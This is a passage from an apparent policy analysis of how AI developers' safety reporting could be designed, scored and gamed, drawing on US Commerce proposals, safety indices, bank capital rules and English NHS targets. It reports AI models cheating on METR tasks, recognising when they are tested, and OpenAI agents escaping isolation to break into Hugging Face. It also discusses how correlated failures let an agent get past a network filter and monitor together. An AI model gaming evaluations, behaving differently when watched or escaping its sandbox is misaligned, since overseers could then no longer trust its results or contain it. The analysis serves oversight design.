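A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. This requirement prevents a company from hiding a training run by staying silent. It would have to make a false statement, which is easier to prove than an omission.

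The section on test results was weaker. The proposal required companies to hand over the results of relevant red-team tests but did not require them to run any. The bureau could have asked how long the testers worked and what access they had, but the answers would have amounted to an indicator only if it asked every company the same questions in the same words each quarter. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the proposal, Chaudhry (2024) asked for wider quarterly reporting to give a more valid picture of red-team results. He also asked for a confidential channel for workers and a registry of large collections of chips, which would have helped the bureau check what companies told it.

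The reporting burden was too small to be a serious objection. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over ten companies, that is 500 hours each, about a quarter of one employee's working year. Even if the estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed only two or three full-time employees.

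The legal basis was more fragile. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information to judge whether American industry can supply the national defence. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment and security software would come to depend on frontier models, so the government needed to know whether those models were reliable, whether attackers could disable them, and whether adversaries could misuse them. Relying on the Act let the executive act without a new law and kept the reports confidential. But the bureau also said the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate frontier model development, so companies couldn't assume that officials would use them only for safety.

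President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The bureau's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), though it may have been left there through administrative inertia. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) notes that neither the bureau nor the federal centre that evaluates AI models has a mandate to demand incident reports. Mehta cites the revocation as a warning against relying on a single executive action.

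### Who should read each report

The Commerce Department planned to keep all the information inside the government, while Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would share some of it more widely.

| Category | What developers would report | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, including data, computation and methods; present and expected uses | Government only |
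| Risks and harms | Results of internal and outside safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, customer screening and audits, including occasions when these failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

Dividing the indicators into three lists lets competitors learn from a company's failures without seeing its commercial secrets. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which discourages free-riding. Competitors and outside experts could receive anonymised versions of embarrassing reports, while the government would normally know which company each report came from. But there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess the company.

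The independent experts would also advise officials on what to ask for. This addresses hidden expertise better than the Commerce proposal did, because a virologist can judge a biological test that a non-specialist official can't. But every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and the categories are hard to separate. For example, a new method for making a model obey its instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial secret.

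The detailed lists are the most useful part of the paper. For biological risk, developers would report the size of the testing team and the testers' skills and methods, as well as the results. These details would reveal some of what a developer did to get a reassuring result, which would otherwise stay hidden. The paper's general list also covers cybersecurity incidents and near misses even when no one is injured, so it would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face breach.

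The paper's three lists contain eight general kinds of information, 15 items on cybersecurity and ten on biosecurity. These are categories of information, and most would need much more definition before they could serve as indicators. For example, a developer could answer a request to describe its security standards in one page or a hundred. The paper also leaves open whether reports should come at fixed times or when a model passes some level of risk.

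Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for companies that take part and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A safe harbour would reduce the fear that a disclosed test result could lead to a lawsuit, but a company might still avoid a test because a bad result could delay a profitable release.

### Grades from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute can't compel anyone to answer questions, so its index relies mainly on published documents, benchmark scores, news reports and a voluntary survey. Five of the nine companies returned the survey for the Summer 2026 edition.

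| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, major incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds, independent oversight | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Control of models in internal use, safety research | D+ |
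| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblower policies | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, published rules for model behaviour | B+ |

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the domains that matched their expertise. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1: Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

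Experts can consider evidence that no formula anticipates. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the experts thought a company mediocre or that half graded it highly and half poorly. A company's grade may also change because the experts changed their weights. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is probably too large for differences in weights to explain, but the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

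The averaging also rewards publicity. If xAI raised its grade for information sharing from a D to a B, its overall score would rise by a third of a point (2.0 ÷ 6), moving it from seventh place to fifth without making any model safer. Two of the indicators in that domain are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. An advocacy group can reasonably ask about these, but a government shouldn't treat them as measures of safety.

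The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it left out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. A government that copied the index would inherit those gaps even though it has the power to fill them.

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It placed OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its outside testing, and five weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ranking may still be right, because OpenAI's practices could have been better than its competitors' and still inadequate. But the break-in shows that a good grade for practices guarantees little about outcomes. The index had also identified a relevant weakness. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

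### What the lists measure

The items on the three lists fall into four groups. Inputs are the resources that go into a model, practices are what the company does to manage risk, capabilities are what the model can do in tests, and outcomes are what happens in the world.

| | Commerce proposal | Kolt and colleagues | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Large training runs, computing clusters | Computation, data, training methods | None |
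| Practices | Security of training and weights, safety measures | Safeguards, monitoring, customer screening, audits | Most of the list, from outside testing to whistleblower policies |
| Capabilities and behaviour in tests | Red-team results, for example on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication | Safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
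| Outcomes | No specific item | Harms, incidents, near misses | Major incidents and the company's response |

By this classification, about 32 of the index's 37 indicators concern practices, disclosures or public positions. That is understandable because the index is built on public documents, but practices are also the easiest area for a company to look better than it is. The Commerce proposal has the opposite bias. Officials would have learned a great deal about who was building large models, but much less about what went wrong afterwards unless they asked.

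### Choosing an indicator

A good indicator would meet six criteria:

- It is relevant to severe harm, so that a change in the figure usually accompanies a change in the danger.
- It has a clear definition, so that two honest companies with the same facts report the same figure.
- An outsider can observe it, at least in part, without taking the company's word.
- It is hard to game.
- It is cheap to collect compared with what officials learn from it.
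- It is stable over time, so that a figure from 2028 is comparable with one from 2026.

Clear definitions require careful wording. For example, the Commerce proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without that sentence, one company could have reported twice as many operations as another for an identical training run.

The criteria also conflict. Companies have years to learn how to game a stable indicator, and a cheap one is often only loosely related to the danger. The ratings below are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several by one grade.

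| Candidate | Relevant to severe harm | Clearly defined | Observable by an outsider | Hard to game | Cheap | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Capability test results | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Incident counts | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Share of agent activity monitored | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
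| Time from event to detection | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |

Training compute is easy to define and partly visible to outsiders through purchases of chips and electricity. But as methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to capability. The bureau expected to revise its thresholds for this reason. Compute is therefore better for deciding which companies must report than for judging how safe they are.

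The share of agent activity that a company monitors affects whether it would notice an agent leaving its test environment. But if "monitored" is loosely defined, a company that records everything its agents do and never reads the records could claim 100%. A better definition would count only sessions that a person or a separate monitoring program examined within, say, 24 hours. Companies would also report separate figures for agents with internet access, because they could otherwise raise their average by monitoring thousands of harmless sessions.

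Time from event to detection does best in the table, but using the average can make a company look worse for searching carefully. Suppose a developer has found nine incidents, each one day after it happened. It then searches its old logs and finds a tenth, 191 days after it happened. Its average rises from 1 day to 20, even though a regulator should want such searches. The median stays at 1 day, so it makes sense to ask for the median and a separate list of the slowest cases. Developers also have to report detection time alongside some measure of how many incidents they miss.

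### When the safer company reports more incidents

Suppose developer A's agents cause 20 reportable incidents in a year and developer B's cause 50. A has good monitoring and B does not.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 50 |
| Incidents detected and reported | 18 | 10 |
| Incidents missed | 2 | 40 |
| Share detected | 90% | 20% |

If both companies report everything they find, the regulator receives 18 reports from A and 10 from B. A looks almost twice as dangerous by raw count, although B has two and a half times as many incidents and fails to detect 20 times as many. If the regulator publishes the counts or fines companies for each incident, A also has a reason to monitor less.

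The regulator can't calculate a company's detection rate from its reports, because it doesn't know how many incidents happened. It could estimate the rate by having an independent team stage incidents without warning. Suppose the team stages 20 at each company, and A detects 18 (90%) while B detects four (20%). Dividing each company's number of real reports by its detection rate gives 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 incidents for A and 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 for B, which ranks the companies correctly.

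With only 20 staged incidents, these estimates are rough. Four detections out of 20 are consistent with a true detection rate from about 6% to 44%, so B might have had as few as 23 incidents or as many as 175. The staged incidents must also resemble real ones, since a company could otherwise do well by detecting only obvious failures. But even a rough estimate corrects the more serious error of treating B as the safer company.

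Incident counts also depend on how much a company's agents run. If A ran ten times as many agents as B, even A's true total of 20 would overstate its danger relative to B. Companies should therefore report both the number of incidents they found and how much their agents ran.

### Why test scores lose their value

Capability tests are more relevant to catastrophic risk than most incident counts, but their results can depend heavily on how the tester scores them. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

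To see how this can happen in a simpler test, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (40 out of 80) if the tester discards the runs with cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. A law that required extra safeguards at 50% would apply under the last two rules but not the first, so a company that could choose the rule would have an incentive to count cheating as failure.

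Fixing a single scoring rule in advance would make companies' results comparable, but it would also hide useful information. A model that cheats often is worrying even if it never reaches the threshold. A regulator should ask how many runs succeeded without cheating, how many failed and how many involved cheating, and then calculate whatever score the law uses.

Test scores, even well-defined ones, are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* attributes this to the close connection between testing and development. Companies compete on benchmarks, so they train their models to do well on them. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, which made it harder to tell ability from familiarity with the questions. Researchers have found that frontier models can sometimes recognise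 that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

The article compares this with Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. Similar behaviour can arise in AI without an engineer intending it, because training may reward a model for whatever raises its score.

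The article overstates the problem when it claims that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation. A company can't easily train a model on a test that an outside evaluator keeps secret and uses once. But secret tests are expensive to replace, and a company that learns roughly what they cover can still prepare for them.

The article's most practical suggestion is that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone shows that it still works. Signs that a framework may no longer work include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, scores that bunch together, and test gains that don't appear in real use. Replacing a test prevents comparison with earlier years, but a regulator could limit this problem by running the old and new tests side by side for a year.

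The article also proposes that oversight specify procedures for reviewing harm instead of fixed targets, such as who takes part and what counts as evidence. Structured reviews might catch dangers that no indicator covers. But a company can hold a review, invite the right people and change nothing, and an official would struggle to prove a violation. Procedures therefore work better as a supplement to indicators than as a replacement.

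### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer makes a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step, rather than reporting on a fixed list of indicators. The EU's Model Report already has some of these features, since a developer must justify its release decision and say when its reasoning would fail.

Safety cases suit a technology that changes quickly. Under a fixed list, every developer might have to report the same hacking score, even if one relies on its model being too weak to attack anything and another relies on strict controls around a very capable model. In a safety case, each developer would present the evidence its own safety claim depends on. The developer, not the official, also has to explain why that evidence is sufficient.

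The approach works poorly if the reader can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent can't attack outside networks. In tests, a network filter missed 5% of attempts and a separate monitor also missed 5%. The developer multiplies the two figures and concludes that only one attempt in 400 would get past both. This is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, as many as one attempt in 20 could succeed. Over 10,000 attempts, that would mean up to 500 successes instead of 25.

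An expert would immediately ask whether the two tests are independent, but an inexperienced official might see two sound tests and a correct multiplication. This is the problem of hidden expertise again, and a long technical document can make it worse by looking thorough. The developer also chooses which arguments to include and has an incentive to leave out those that weaken its case.

A regulator could pay independent specialists to write the best case against release, so that officials have two arguments to compare. It could also require the developer to commit in advance to what figures would prove its case wrong. In this example, the developer might promise to withdraw the agent if more than 1% of staged attacks got past both safeguards. An official with little technical knowledge could then check the result against the promise, provided someone else had staged the attacks.

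### Early-warning metrics modelled on bank rules

Mehta proposes tying safeguards to indicators automatically, much as bank regulators do. Under the international Basel rules, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital to absorb losses. Mehta would require stronger controls on riskier AI models that companies use internally, such as tighter network isolation, limits on the tools an agent can use, or more independent audits. He bases these requirements on three metrics.

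Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions. The formula is *C* × *A* × *R*. *C* is the effective computation used in training. *A* is a score from 0 to 1 for how independently the model can act, and *R* is a similar score for how many systems and users it could affect.

Cumulative red-team hours measure the time experts spend attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with more access. Mehta's illustrative weights are 1.0 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If the testers are equally independent, 200 hours with full access would count the same as 1,000 hours with question-only access.

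The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint under pressure. It has the same weaknesses as other test scores.

Mehta expects companies to game these metrics as banks have gamed theirs. Banks that calculate risk with their own models can choose assumptions that make their assets look safer, which reduces the capital they need. An AI developer could do the same with *A* and *R*. If a model used 2 × 10^26 operations and a standard method gives it 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, its compute-at-risk is 8 × 10^25. If the developer argues for 0.5 and 0.25 instead, the figure falls to 2.5 × 10^25, less than a third of the original, without any change to the model.

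Basel regulators responded with a floor that stops a bank's own calculation from going below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. In the AI example, the same floor would be 5.8 × 10^25. Mehta proposes standard tables for assigning the scores, publishing both the company's figure and the standard one, and audits with penalties for material misreporting. Publishing both figures is an especially good idea because officials can then look where the gap is large. He also prefers thresholds that move, since companies find it harder to time their releases around them than around fixed ones.

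These measures don't prevent every kind of gaming. A company could buy hundreds of hours from testers who repeat the same easy attacks, so Mehta suggests discounting duplicated work. Low robustness scores and few testing hours would trigger stricter controls, but a company that had trained its model on the standard tests could appear to have neither problem.

The reach score has a more serious flaw. A model in a sealed test environment gets an *R* close to zero, and multiplying by it makes the model's compute-at-risk almost zero too. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated in July 2026, so the metric would probably have rated them as low risk until they escaped. Mehta would apply a small minimum value of *R* to very capable models. But with a minimum of 0.05, a sealed model would still score only a twentieth of what it would with the highest reach score. The reach score should also account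 for the chance that isolation fails, which is often the main danger in a test of hacking ability.

Mehta makes a stronger case for comparing companies with each other. If the same jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's safeguards) works on models from two or more companies within one reporting period, a central office could warn the rest. No company can see that pattern on its own. The office can see it only if companies describe their findings in the same terms, which is a good reason to standardise at least some of what they report.

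Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Accountants can audit a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent record of what a model can do. Other banks and investors also continuously judge a bank's risk, while AI developers face no such market test. And a central bank can lend money in a financial crisis, but nobody can similarly undo the spread of a dangerous AI system. Mehta also takes seriously the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. He answers that the metrics should be tested in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

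He reports no such pilot in his paper. Until one succeeds, a regulator would learn more by collecting the components separately: training compute, each agent's network access, the hours testers spent and the access they had. Officials could then see which component had changed, and companies would have no combined score to optimise.

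## English hospital and ambulance targets: how indicators were gamed

Each year from 2001 to 2005, officials rated England's National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals and ambulances, from zero to three stars. Each rating combined many indicators into one score, and the government punished managers for a low one. The ratings covered hospitals first and ambulance services from 2002. By the middle of the decade they applied to about 600 organisations.

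*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that each rating summarised about 50 targets and indicators. A few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, mattered far more than the rest, which formed a "balanced scorecard". For example, ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A trust that reached less than 65% received enough penalty points from that failure alone to be rated zero.

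A bad rating had serious consequences for managers and staff. The health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Three-star trusts gained more freedom from central control.

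Publicity can change behaviour even when nobody loses a job. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a comparison of some hospitals' safety, gave the managers of other hospitals a private report, and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve, although the worst of them didn't lose patients because of it. This supports publishing some indicators for AI developers, who also care about their reputations. But the same pressure gives a company a reason to improve its figures without improving safety.

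### What improved

The figures for the key targets improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. The number of people waiting more than a year for a first planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006).

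Ambulance services offer a more informative comparison, because the ratings treated four similar standards differently. Bevan and Hamblin counted how many trusts met each one:

| Standard | Place in the ratings | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Trusts meeting it, 2003–04 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
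| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The eight-minute key target had a large effect, while trusts did about as badly on the scorecard standard as on the one that carried no target. The scorecard may have had some influence, since response times for less urgent calls got worse when the government dropped that standard for six months in 2004. Managers also couldn't know in advance what result they needed on the scorecard, because it depended on how other trusts did. Still, a government that adds an indicator to a long list shouldn't expect much to change if the consequences depend on a few other indicators.

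### How trusts gamed the targets

The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, found that one ambulance service had changed response times of just over eight minutes to just under. It then examined the records of every English service. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response time increases. In about a third of services, it dropped sharply at exactly eight minutes. The inspectors used the number of responses that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of the services with a sharp drop, the recorded number fell outside the range that chance would explain.

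A regulator could run the same check on AI developers' reports, for example by looking for a cluster of incidents that companies say they discovered exactly 15 days before filing. But an ambulance trust answers thousands of calls a year, while a developer with 20 incidents would file too few reports for a cluster to stand out.

Control room staff in Wiltshire manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A (life-threatening) calls between April 2005 and July 2006, even though inspectors had already identified their service as one of the worst offenders. Trusts also had discretion over which calls to put in category A, and the share they put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to how quickly an ambulance could arrive, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

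Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this.

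Bevan and Hood compare these responses with three patterns from Soviet factories, which also had to meet targets from above:

- **Ratchet effects.** Managers hold back if they expect this year's result to become next year's target. Suppose an AI developer could cut its median time to detect an incident from 10 days to 2. If the regulator sets each year's limit at the previous year's result, the developer does better to report 9 days, then 8, and keep the remaining improvement in reserve.
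- **Threshold effects.** A pass mark gives those below it a reason to improve but gives those above it no reason to stay there. Some ambulance trusts allegedly moved vehicles from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients within eight minutes. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just below 10^26 operations.
- **Output distortions.** Managers meet a target by neglecting work that has none. An eye service in Bristol met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result.

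Regulators face a trade-off between ratchet effects and threshold effects. A fixed target for every company removes the reason to hold back, since good results don't lead to a harder target the next year, but it encourages companies to cluster around the pass mark. Individual targets based on past results discourage this clustering but give companies a reason to hold back.

Gaming can also spread. A manager who reports honestly and gets one star, while a neighbour adjusts the records and gets three, learns that honest reporting is penalised. Bevan and Hood couldn't measure how common gaming was because nobody systematically audited the data, but in the investigations they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations were gaming.

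### How much of the improvement was real

The evidence doesn't justify dismissing the improvement as an illusion, as some writers do. Schuster's *Performance, not theatre*, for example, denies that ambulances produced more value for citizens after the ratings began. But the inspectorate estimated that corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. The estimate leaves out any gain from reclassifying calls, so it doesn't show how many more patients ambulances reached in time. In emergency departments, the share of patients who reported spending less than four hours there also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later.

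The best evidence that targets worked comes from comparing England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but didn't publish hospitals' waiting times or threaten their managers in the same way. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares how waiting times changed in the two countries after 2000. It estimates that the English policy cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days.

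These estimates assume that English waits would otherwise have followed the Scottish trend, which matters because most of the 13-day gap came from waits getting longer in Scotland. The assumption is plausible, since Wales and Northern Ireland had similar trends to Scotland, and the result held when Propper and colleagues accounted for health spending, staffing and medical need. In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, they found that England improved relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the comparison was sensitive to which they used. The Office of Health Economics (2016) puts the improvement in the share of patients waiting over six months at about 6 or 7 percentage points.

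Propper and colleagues also looked for the side effects that critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish trend implied. They didn't treat fewer emergency patients or discharge people sooner, and there was no sign that they made urgent patients wait so that others could be treated within the target time. Death rates didn't rise. Hospitals did manipulate their waiting lists by suspending or removing patients, but the researchers concluded from their measures of quality that this hadn't harmed patients' health.

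Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour emergency target and found little evidence of them. The pressure behind a target also seems to matter. Australia introduced a four-hour target in 2009, and the results varied considerably with how much emphasis each state government put on it, according to *New Zealand's emergency department target*.

The positive and negative findings are compatible. Propper and colleagues' measures of quality relied heavily on deaths, so they would not show that a patient in Bristol had gone blind, and a few hospitals can behave badly without noticeably changing a national average. The targets probably shortened waits substantially, gaming exaggerated the gains, and some patients suffered serious harm that the ratings didn't measure.

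AI regulators should be cautious about expecting similar gains. Almost everyone agreed that waits in England were too long, and every patient could tell how long they had waited. AI safety has no single measure with such broad support, and few outsiders can contradict a developer's figures. The government could also replace a hospital's chief executive, which it can't do at a private company.

### Why effort moves towards what is measured

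In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic model, a worker has several tasks, and whoever pays or supervises them can measure only some of the results. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others. Rewarding a measured task makes time spent on it more valuable to the worker, so they move hours from unmeasured tasks until an extra hour on either is equally worthwhile. A stronger reward moves more hours. The best reward is therefore weaker than it would be if the measured task were the only one, and it can be zero if the neglected work matters enough.

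Suppose an AI developer has 200 staff hours a week to divide between two safety tasks. One is running standard tests, and the developer reports the hours spent on them to a regulator. The other is exploring its models for unanticipated failures, work that the regulator can't measure. The developer finds the most problems in the first hours on either task, so let each task's contribution to safety be the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives √100 + √100 = 20, the most that 200 hours can achieve.

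Suppose the regulator praises developers for hours spent on testing, and the developer values the praise for each hour as much as 0.214 units of safety. It will move hours from exploration to testing until it spends 196 on testing and 4 on exploration. At that point, another hour of testing adds only 0.036 units of safety, but the praise raises its value to the developer to 0.25, the same as another hour of exploration.

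| | Hours of testing (reported) | Hours of exploration (unreported) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 100 | 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Reward, same staff | 196 | 4 | 14 + 2 = 16 |
| Reward, 60 extra staff hours | 196 | 64 | 14 + 8 = 22 |

With the same staff, the reported figure almost doubles while safety falls by a fifth. If the company instead adds 60 staff hours and spends them on exploration, safety rises. The regulator sees 196 hours of testing in both cases. This is why Bevan and Hood warn that a government can't tell from a met target whether all is well or the organisation has neglected everything else.

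English hospitals as a whole seem to have been closer to the last row, since they treated more patients without an obvious decline elsewhere. The Bristol eye service was closer to the middle row. Frontier developers have plenty of money, but people who can find unexpected failures in advanced models are scarce, so a new target may draw them away from other safety work.

The example also assumes that the developer divided its time well to begin with. If it had been spending only 4 hours on testing and 196 on exploration, a modest reward for testing would have improved safety. A regulator should therefore reserve its strongest incentives for work that companies clearly neglect and outsiders can measure well, as was the case with reducing long waits in England.

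### How many indicators to require

According to Bevan and Hood's summary, Holmström and Milgrom showed that measuring more tasks does not solve the problem. Neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can remove serious distortion, so a regulator can only choose which kind it would rather have.

With a short list of indicators, managers know what matters and officials can check each figure properly. If a regulator has 60 working days a year to verify each company's figures, it can spend 12 days on each of five indicators but little more than one on each of fifty. Even apparently simple figures need checking. In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 English trusts and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

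A short list of indicators leaves other aspects of performance unmeasured. The list behind the star ratings was not short, yet one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A regulator that checked AI developers only on biological risk and incident reporting might encourage them to move staff away from securing model weights.

A long list of indicators covers more of a company's work, but it takes longer to compile and lets the company choose which indicators to do well on. If a company must pass 40 of 50 indicators, it can ignore the ten most difficult, which may include the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. Some indicators on a long list will also improve by chance. If a company's safety hasn't changed and each of 50 indicators is equally likely to improve or worsen, about 25 will improve, and the company can put those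 in its annual report.

Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which measure something well enough for officials to act on the reading, and "tin openers", such as a hospital's crude death rate, which only suggest where to investigate. Most AI safety indicators, including incident counts, are tin openers.

It therefore makes sense to attach consequences to a few indicators that officials can verify, and to collect a longer list without targets to guide inspectors. England moved in this direction in April 2011, when its emergency target became one of several indicators on a quality dashboard (*Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*). Without penalties, the longer list will probably do little to change companies' behaviour, as the ambulance scorecard suggests, but it can still show inspectors where companies have stopped making an effort.

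### Making indicators harder to game

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses several ways to make gaming harder, each with a cost. Applied to AI developers, four of them would look roughly like this:

| Remedy | Example for AI developers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | An outside evaluator keeps its test questions secret | Companies gradually work out what the test covers, so the evaluator must keep replacing it |
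| Randomisation | The regulator draws lots to decide which figures to audit | Companies may consider the result unfair, and random weights may not match what matters |
| Diversification | The regulator asks for several measures of how well a company monitors its agents | More measures add complexity, and one trick may defeat all of them |
| Specification after the fact | The regulator decides at the end of the year which indicators count | Officials gain discretion that they could abuse, and companies get feedback late |

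Randomisation is especially useful when the regulator could measure any one task but can't measure every task each year. Suppose, in the earlier example, that officials could verify hours of exploration by interviewing staff and reading their notes. Each year they toss a coin to decide whether to audit testing or exploration, and they praise the company only for the hours they audited. An hour on either task now has the same chance of earning praise, so the company does best to return to an even split, and safety returns to 20. Randomisation wouldn't help if officials couldn't measure exploration at all.

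Secrecy has legal as well as practical limits. A government can hide the questions in a test, but it can't reasonably fine a company for breaking a standard the company wasn't allowed to see. Bevan and Hood's comparison with speed cameras suggests a sensible compromise. Drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Similarly, AI developers could know all the indicators but not which figures inspectors would check.

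Choosing indicators afterwards is harder to defend, because officials could pick those that make a disfavoured company look bad. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting measures that everyone knew about in advance, and leaving it to an uninvolved third party. He also recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. This takes little effort and would have caught some of the English problems. For example, anyone who asked how a hospital might meet a target for new appointments could have thought of cancelling follow-up appointments.

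Manheim supports these remedies with examples but doesn't test them. Bevan and Hood also want an independent body to audit performance data. Audits would address falsified response times more directly than any of the four remedies, because choosing better indicators helps little if staff can rewrite the figures.

### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, tested some of these ideas on simulated firms. The 80 firms in each market chose repeatedly among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. Firms tried different strategies, repeated the profitable ones, and sometimes copied profitable competitors. The simulation compared five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of 240 periods for each.

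The main measure was the share of firms that stayed just inside the legal limit. The limit began at 0.58 on a scale of risk, and a firm counted if its actual risk was no more than 0.045 below the limit in force. Harm to consumers had its own index. Four of the five versions are relevant here:

| Type of regulation | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 36.7% | 0.175 |
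| Precise, fixed rules | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rules, regularly updated | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rules, regularly updated, with measures against gaming | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Firms moved closer to the limit when the rules were precise, and regular updates barely changed this. The measures against gaming, randomised audits and an outcome check, reduced harm without increasing the expected number of audits. The outcome check triggered intervention when there were signs of actual harm, even if a firm had met the formal rule.

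The outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomisation raised harm only to 0.179. Replacing both measures with one-third more audits left harm at 0.196. About 80% of firms still used strategies near or beyond the edge of the law, and as firms adapted, their use of loopholes rose slightly, from 11.4% under precise, fixed rules to 12.6%.

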